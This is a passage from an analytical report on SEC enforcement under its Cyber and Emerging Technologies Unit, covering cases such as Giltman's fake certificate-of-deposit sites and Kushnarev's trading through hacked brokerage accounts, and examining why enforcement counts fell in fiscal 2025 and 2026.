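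The SEC (2022) alleged that Allen Giltman, a former registered investment professional, bought internet advertisements aimed at people looking for certificates of deposit with high interest rates. These certificates are bank deposits that pay a fixed rate for a set period, and many people consider them among the safest places for savings. The advertisements led to websites that Giltman had helped create, some copying real financial firms and others representing invented ones. The certificates did not exist, and the victims, mostly older people investing their retirement savings, lost at least $40 million.

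In April 2022, before CETU inherited the case, Giltman consented to an injunction that barred him from the securities business. The final judgment of September 11, 2025 therefore added little more than a formal disgorgement order, which the criminal restitution order already covered. Unlike the owners of the Morocoin companies, Giltman was a known person in California whom prosecutors could send to prison.

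### Kushnarev

The SEC sued Dmitrii Kushnarev, a Russian national, over hundreds of hacked brokerage accounts in the United States and Canada. It alleges that between March 2014 and May 2021 he or people working with him used the accounts to place trades that benefited him, without the owners' knowledge.

The scheme first relied on thinly traded shares, which so few people buy or sell that a single large order can move the price. Kushnarev would buy some of these shares through accounts he had opened under false names. A hacked account would then buy a large number of the same shares, pushing up the price, and he would sell his, some to the hacked account and some to traders who had nothing to do with the scheme. He also sometimes profited from falling prices by selling borrowed shares during an attack and buying them back for less afterwards.

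In one of the SEC's examples, from April 27, 2016, four of Kushnarev's accounts bought shares in Cryoport, then a thinly traded Nasdaq company, for $2.51 to $2.60 each between 10:50 and 11:08 a.m. At 11:51 a hacked account began buying, and within seven minutes it had bought 46,200 shares for about $125,000. On an average day, only about 18,000 Cryoport shares were traded. The price peaked at $2.85. From 11:56 Kushnarev's accounts sold their shares at $2.74 to $2.80 for a total of about $78,700, making a profit of about $7,000. The stock closed at $2.52, so the hacked customer's shares were worth about $8,600 less than they had cost.

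Around April 2019, Kushnarev allegedly moved from shares to thinly traded options, which give their holder the right to buy or sell a security at a set price. He chose "out-of-the-money" options, which would be worthless if exercised immediately and so tend to be cheap. He then offered them at inflated prices and the hacked accounts bought them, so he no longer had to push up a market price and hope to sell before it fell. In May 2021, for example, he bought options on shares in First Business Financial Services for between $0.20 and $0.50. A hacked account bought them from him at $2, and he received $15,600, including $12,680 in profit.

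The SEC says Kushnarev made about $31 million in gross proceeds over seven years but only $1.5 million in net profit. Gross proceeds are everything he received from selling securities, before subtracting what he paid for them. His profit was about 5% of his proceeds overall, but about 9% in the Cryoport trade, 81% in the First Business trade and 3% in a 2018 trade in Evofem Biosciences shares, another of the SEC's examples. The $31 million figure shows how much he traded, not how much he gained or the account holders lost, and the complaint gives no total for their losses.

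The SEC refers repeatedly to unknown people who may have worked with Kushnarev, and does not claim that he carried out every intrusion himself. Much of its case therefore rests on the timing of his trades. The SEC says he traded at least 380 securities on the days hackers were manipulating them, which would be very hard to explain as coincidence. It also has to show that the accounts were his, since he allegedly used more than 20 false identities. The agency thanked 27 foreign regulators for their help.

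A trial still looks unlikely. By April 2026 the SEC had not managed to deliver its complaint to Kushnarev, whose last known address was near Moscow (Caswell, 2026, *SEC's case against Russian hacker Kushnarev stalled*). Russia refuses to pass on such papers from the United States, so the SEC asked the court to let it send them by email. The SEC might still win a default judgment. Courthouse News reported that a San Francisco judge entered one against Igors Nagaicevs, another trader accused of using hijacked accounts, even though the SEC had failed to serve him.

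### Hacking for unpublished information

CETU was also supposed to pursue people who hack companies for material nonpublic information, but it appears to have brought no new cases of this kind in its first year. The two best-known cases began earlier.

The SEC sued Vladislav Kliushin and four others in 2021 for allegedly hacking two companies that help businesses file reports with the agency. The defendants made at least $82.5 million by trading on earnings announcements before publication, according to the SEC (2025). Kliushin was convicted in the parallel criminal case, but the president commuted his nine-year sentence in July 2024 as part of a prisoner exchange. He did not oppose the SEC's request for final judgment in its own case, and the court ruled in the agency's favor on May 22, 2025. The judgment falls within CETU's first year, but the Market Abuse Unit did the work behind it.

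The SEC (2024) sued Robert Westbrook, a British citizen, on September 27, 2024, five months before CETU was created. It alleged that he hacked five US companies and made about $3.75 million by trading ahead of at least 14 earnings announcements. Staff from the New York office, the Market Abuse Unit and CETU's predecessor investigated the case. One of them, Thomas Bedkowski, later worked on the Morocoin case for CETU, so the new unit kept some experience with hacking cases.

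In the closest new case, the SEC (2025) accused Justin Chen and Jun Zhen, former employees of another company that helps businesses with their filings, of a $2 million insider-trading scheme in August 2025. The SEC alleged that they learned of coming mergers and earnings through their jobs, and did not allege any hacking.

### Cybersecurity disclosure and compliance

The SEC retreated on cybersecurity disclosure, one of CETU's two remaining priorities, when it dropped the SolarWinds case on November 20, 2025.

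The SEC accused SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, of misleading investors about weaknesses that Russian hackers later exploited. It also argued that the company's poor cybersecurity broke the rules on internal accounting controls. A judge rejected that theory in July 2024 because those rules concern financial reporting (Warren, Magee and Kernisky, 2025, *2025 Cybersecurity and AI Year in Review*). However, he allowed the SEC to pursue its claim that a security statement on the company's website was misleading. The two sides announced a settlement in July 2025 but ended the case four months later without settling.

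The SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025) cited the 2024 ruling and the agency's own discretion, and added that the decision to dismiss did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. The ruling only partly explains the dismissal, since the website claim had survived it. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* suggests that the SEC may be less willing to bring fraud claims over companies' public statements about cybersecurity. That seems reasonable, particularly as no new case of this kind from CETU's first year has come to light.

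The SEC brought a case on compliance, the other remaining priority. Five days after it dropped SolarWinds, it ordered the brokerage and advisory firm M Holdings Securities to pay $325,000 over inadequate safeguards across its network of member firms. Intruders had broken into several email accounts, affecting about 8,500 people, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC orders Portland-based hybrid firm to pay $325k over cybersecurity lapses* (2025). FX News Group's *M Holdings to pay $325k fine to settle SEC charges* reported that the SEC found M Holdings knew many member firms still lacked basic protections, such as a second login check, as late as March 2024.

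The firm had also neglected its program for preventing identity theft. Lowenstein Sandler's *SEC Brings Cybersecurity and Identity Theft Controls Case Against Registered Investment Adviser* explains that firms must have a written program for spotting and responding to warning signs, and must update it as the risks change. The case fits CETU's compliance priority well, but it is unclear whether the unit worked on it.

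## Why the SEC's case count fell in fiscal 2025

CETU brought its first cases while the SEC as a whole was bringing far fewer. On April 7, 2026, more than six months after the fiscal year ended, the agency reported 456 enforcement actions for fiscal 2025. Meharban, Esmaili and Cohen (2026), partners at the law firm Sidley Austin, called this the lowest total in at least 20 years.

### Three totals for one year

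The 456 actions include 303 standalone actions, which are new cases, and 69 follow-on proceedings, in which the SEC tries to bar or suspend someone because of an earlier conviction or order. The SEC's announcement does not describe the other 84. Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s FY 2025 Enforcement Results* (2026) identifies them as delinquent-filing actions, which the SEC brings against companies that have not filed required reports.

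For fiscal 2024, the SEC had reported 583 actions, of which 431 were standalone.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone actions | 431 | 303 | −30% |
| Follow-on and delinquent-filing actions | 152 | 153 | +1% |
| All actions | 583 | 456 | −22% |

The whole decline was in standalone actions, the category that best reflects which new cases the agency chose to pursue. Patterson Belknap's *SEC Enforcement Results for FY 2025* (2026) reports that the 303 standalone actions were the fewest since at least 2013. But the count was already falling under Gensler. Debevoise's *SEC’s Enforcement Division Issues 2025 Report That Shuns Knuckleballs* (2026) notes that the fiscal 2024 total was a ten-year low. Standalone actions fell 14% that year, from 501, and about twice as steeply in fiscal 2025.

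In January 2026, before the official results came out, Paul, Weiss' *SEC Enforcement* (2026) reported that "new enforcement actions" had fallen 27% to 313. The firm took the number from a Law360 article by Gerald Hodgkins and two co-authors, who left out follow-on proceedings and suspensions of delinquent filers. The 313 is therefore an estimate of the official 303, not of the 456. It is probably ten higher because outside counters have to classify cases themselves.

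### The $17.9 billion

The SEC also reported orders for $17.9 billion in monetary relief, more than double the $8.2 billion of fiscal 2024. The total included about $10.8 billion in disgorgement and interest and about $7.2 billion in civil penalties. Most of the money came from a case that predated Biden's presidency, although ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Fines Surge on Biden Enforcements Now Shifting Under Trump* (2026) attributed the surge to cases from his presidency.

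According to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results* (2026), $14.9 billion, or 83% of total monetary relief, came from the litigation over Robert Allen Stanford's $8 billion Ponzi scheme. That suit was filed in 2009, and the final judgment came in January 2025. About $0.3 billion more was deemed satisfied by orders in other cases. Excluding both sums leaves $2.7 billion, made up of $1.4 billion in disgorgement and interest and $1.3 billion in penalties. Insurance Journal's *SEC Enforcement Activity Drops Dramatically as Agency ‘Resets’* (2026) gives $2.7 billion as the total without Stanford, but that figure also excludes the deemed-satisfied money.

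The $2.7 billion has no published equivalent for earlier years, because the SEC had not previously separated out deemed-satisfied sums. It is two thirds below the $8.2 billion for fiscal 2024, but only the 2025 figure excludes both those sums and an exceptionally large case. Paul, Weiss' figure of $808 million in "total monetary settlements" is narrower still, because its study covers only public companies and their subsidiaries.

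### The rush before the inauguration

The SEC filed 58% of the year's actions before Trump's inauguration on January 20, 2025, according to Cooley. That is about 264 actions in the first 16 weeks of the fiscal year, or 17 a week, and about 192 in the remaining 36 weeks, or five a week. Morrison Foerster also puts the earlier share at more than half, while Insurance Journal puts it at "nearly half". Even if the split were equal, the weekly rate would have fallen by more than 50%.

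Three days before the inauguration, Gensler's SEC announced a record first quarter of fiscal 2025, with 118 standalone actions between October and December 2024. In its results, reprinted by CLS Blue Sky Blog, the current Commission describes the same months as "an unprecedented rush" to bring cases before the change of president.

Cornerstone Research's *SEC Enforcement Activity* (2025), written with New York University, gives the clearest breakdown of the fiscal year by SEC chair, but it covers only actions against public companies and their subsidiaries. The SEC brought 52 of these actions before Gensler left, two under Acting Chairman Uyeda and two under Atkins. Paul, Weiss applies Gensler's 93% share to all enforcement actions, which greatly overstates how completely the SEC stopped bringing cases after he left.

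Cornerstone also compared earlier changes of leadership. The numbers below for 2013 to 2021 are calculated from its rounded percentages.

| Fiscal year | Before the outgoing chair left | After | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 5 | 32 | 37 |
| 2017 | 34 | 31 | 65 |
| 2021 | 19 | 34 | 53 |
| 2025 | 52 | 4 | 56 |

The SEC's new leaders brought four such actions in the rest of fiscal 2025, compared with 31 to 34 in the rest of each earlier transition year. A slowdown after a change of leadership is normal, but this one was unusually large. This could be partly because Gensler's staff had already filed the cases that were ready.

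However, a rush cannot explain why the annual total fell. A case that the staff filed in January instead of June counts towards fiscal 2025 either way, and a case brought forward from fiscal 2026 adds to the 2025 total. Without the rush, the official count would probably have been even lower.

The SEC brought only 16 public-company cases in fiscal 2026, down 71% and the fewest in Cornerstone and NYU's data, which begin in fiscal 2010 (Randall, 2026, *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins*). It had brought 68 in fiscal 2022, the first full year after the previous change of administration. If the rush had reduced the count mainly by using up finished investigations, cases should have recovered once the staff had completed new ones.

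### Staff losses and changes at the top

Paul, Weiss counts staff cuts and a reorganization of the Enforcement Division among the likely causes of the decline in cases. The SEC had 5,000 employees and 2,000 contractors under Gensler, but 4,200 employees and 1,700 contractors by May 20, 2025. The Enforcement Division still had more than 1,000 staff in April 2026, according to InvestmentNews' *Woodcock returns to SEC to lead enforcement arm amid strategic reset* (2026). In November 2026, Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division* reported that the division had lost hundreds of people in two years.

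Staff losses seem more likely to have prolonged the decline in cases than to have caused it. Losing experienced investigators must have made cases harder to bring, but the slowdown began before the cuts. News that hundreds of employees were accepting buyouts emerged only in late March 2025, and the reorganization followed in April. By then, the SEC had gone two months with hardly any new public-company cases. The later fall in standalone actions was also about twice the fall in the agency's workforce in percentage terms.

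The division also went through several leaders. Atkins became chairman in April 2025, but Margaret Ryan, a former military appeals judge, did not take over as enforcement director until September 2, four weeks before the fiscal year ended. Cornerstone suggested that activity might increase as she settled in. The SEC announced two new deputy directors in January 2026, according to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Year-End Update* (2026).

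Ryan resigned within months. *SEC Names David Woodcock to Lead Division of Enforcement Under Atkins Reset* (Nicholson, 2026) reports that Sam Waldon was acting director until Woodcock, a former head of the SEC's Fort Worth office, started on May 4. Such turnover can delay decisions about which investigations to pursue, but it does not explain why the agency stopped bringing some kinds of cases.

Paul, Weiss also cites former deputy director Antonia Apps, who attributed part of the slowdown to the 43-day government shutdown. The shutdown fell entirely in fiscal 2026, so it cannot have affected the 2025 count.

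### The move away from record-keeping cases

The Commission says it chose to change direction. Its main example of the work it has given up is "off-channel" communications cases, which were brought against financial firms that failed to keep work messages employees had sent through unapproved channels. The previous leadership had brought 95 of these cases since fiscal 2022 and obtained $2.3 billion in penalties. According to the Commission, these cases, the seven dismissed crypto cases and six cases over who counts as a securities "dealer" all identified no direct harm to investors.

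Off-channel cases disappeared during fiscal 2025, after Gensler left. Cornerstone counted nine against public companies and subsidiaries in January 2025 alone, although Morrison Foerster lists off-channel cases among the types missing from that fiscal year.

These examples are too few to account for the decline. The three groups total 108 cases over more than three years, while standalone actions fell by 128 in a single year. The Commission may have stopped bringing other minor cases too, but it also brought fewer cases in areas it calls priorities. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity* counted only ten accounting and auditing actions in 2025, down 68%. Some accounting cases concern weak controls rather than fraud, but false accounts can cost investors a great deal. The Commission lists disclosure violations by companies among the conduct that directly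 harms investors.

Better evidence supports a change in the mix of cases. Gibson Dunn found that actions over offering fraud (fraud in selling investments) had doubled under Atkins, while those over public-company reporting had halved. The Commission says that nearly nine in ten standalone actions under Uyeda and Atkins charged individuals, compared with about two thirds for the whole year. Cases against individuals can take more work than a settlement with a bank over missing messages, because a person facing a ban or a fraud finding has more reason to fight.

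The Cross-Border Task Force is part of the same change of direction. The SEC formed it in September 2025 to deal with fraud by people abroad, including "ramp-and-dump" schemes and the intermediaries, or gatekeepers, involved in them. It existed for less than a month of fiscal 2025, so it can hardly have affected that year's total. The SEC still mentions the task force alongside its fiscal 2025 cases against foreign fraud, most of which other staff must have built. The task force more plausibly had an effect in fiscal 2026, when the agency suspended trading 13 times over suspected manipulation of Asia-based companies' securities.

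### The dispute over numbers

Atkins argues that counting cases gives staff the wrong incentives. If the agency rewards them only for bringing actions, they have less reason to recommend closing a weak investigation and more reason to stretch the law. The Commission accordingly reported in its fiscal 2025 results that it had investigated and closed 1,095 matters. Cooley notes that the Commission had not disclosed such a figure before, so there is no way to tell whether 1,095 is unusually high. The figure also does not show how many of the closed investigations were weak.

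Bradley's *In First Public Speech, SEC's Director of Enforcement Sheds Light on Priorities* (2026) reports that Ryan rejected the idea that enforcement was no longer a priority in her first public speech as director, in February 2026. Woodcock answered the same criticism in May, saying that the Commission had changed course deliberately and that he wanted to take the program "back to basics". His remarks are excerpted in *SEC Enforcement* (2026), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net.

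Hodgkins, a lawyer at Covington whose count Paul, Weiss had used, disputes that history. In *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale*, Hodgkins argues that the new approach departs from decades of practice, because the SEC has always enforced rules meant to prevent harm as well as punishing fraud. On this view, the lack of an injured investor is no reason to object to a record-keeping case, since the rule is there partly so that investigators can find the messages if someone does commit fraud.

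Hodgkins' argument is stronger against abandoning preventive rules than against enforcing them less often. The SEC could reasonably decide that 95 cases over the same failing were enough to warn firms. It also still brings cases under such rules. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), co-written by Waldon, lists fiscal 2026 cases over the custody of client assets, customer data and suspicious-activity reports.

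The SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in fiscal 2025, nearly 19% more than the year before. Many may have been duplicates or baseless, but a shortage of leads is not a convincing explanation for the fall in cases. The SEC could still bring some of the cases it passed over, since it usually has five years or more to sue, according to Patterson Belknap.

### Whether fraud cases followed

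One explanation the Commission offers is that fraud cases often take two or more years to produce results. This implies that a switch to fraud would lower the count at first and raise it later, which later results can test. The SEC (2026) published its results for fiscal 2026, the first full year under Atkins, on November 10, 2026.

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone actions | 303 | 235 | −22% |
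| Follow-on proceedings | 69 | 113 | +64% |
| Delinquent-filing actions | 84 | None listed | – |
| All actions | 456 | 348 | −24% |
| Monetary relief, adjusted | $2.7 billion | $860 million | −68% |
| Money returned to investors | $262 million | $731 million | +179% |

The adjusted sums allow a fairer comparison than the headline totals because they exclude deemed-satisfied amounts in both years and the Stanford judgments in 2025. The 348 actions were the fewest since 1991, according to a Reuters review of agency statistics. Almost half of them were follow-on proceedings or suits from two sweeps over false Form ADV filings. If the SEC counted each of the 44 Form ADV suits announced in November 2025 and August 2026 separately, they made up 19% of its standalone actions. Earlier years had sweeps too, but these suits hardly fit the description of fraud cases that need years of work, because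 the SEC brought the 38 August suits over forms filed in 2025 and 2026.

Public-company cases are also evidence against the Commission's explanation. Those involving issuers' reporting and disclosure fell from about 22 to eight. Randall reports that their share of public-company cases rose from 39% to 50%, and presents this as a sign of the new focus on accounting and financial fraud. These figures exclude frauds by private companies and individuals, on which the SEC has concentrated. WilmerHale says that offering fraud and investment-adviser matters dominated the standalone cases of fiscal 2026.

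It is too early to reject the two-year claim. An investigation that began when Atkins took office in April 2025 would reach two years in April 2027, so fiscal 2027 will be a better test. But the delay applies only to new investigations, and the SEC already had fraud investigations under way when the administration changed. Some fraud cases also take less time. The SEC sued over Morocoin 11 months after the alleged scheme ended.

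Activity picked up late in fiscal 2026. Brattle, an economic consulting firm that keeps its own tally, counted 92 actions from October 2025 to March 2026, down from 312 in the same months a year earlier (*First Half of FY26 SEC Enforcement Activity*, 2026). That comparison exaggerates the underlying fall because the later period included the shutdown and the earlier one included Gensler's rush. Brattle later estimated 308 actions for all of fiscal 2026, 99 of them in September, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Actions Drop to Estimated 308 in Fiscal 2026* (2026). That implies 216 in the second half, more than twice as many as in the first. WilmerHale reports that the SEC's leaders regard the year as a starting point and want the division to do more.

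The rise in money returned to investors is weak evidence about recent enforcement. The SEC has to win a case, collect the money and work out who should receive it before paying anyone, so much of the $731 million probably comes from older cases.

### CETU in the totals

The fiscal 2025 results list three emerging-technology cases but give no total for CETU. Records show that the unit worked on three of that year's new suits, against Palafox, Kim and Kushnarev. That is less than 2% of the roughly 192 actions the SEC filed after the inauguration. CETU probably worked on others, but even several times as many would barely have changed the national count. So the fall from 583 to 456 actions is not evidence of how well the unit performed, and neither is the Commission's emphasis on fraud.

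The same measure would make the unit look far more productive a year later. CETU's 38 Form ADV suits make up 16% of the SEC's standalone actions in fiscal 2026 if the agency counted them separately, while the far more elaborate Morocoin case counts as one action.
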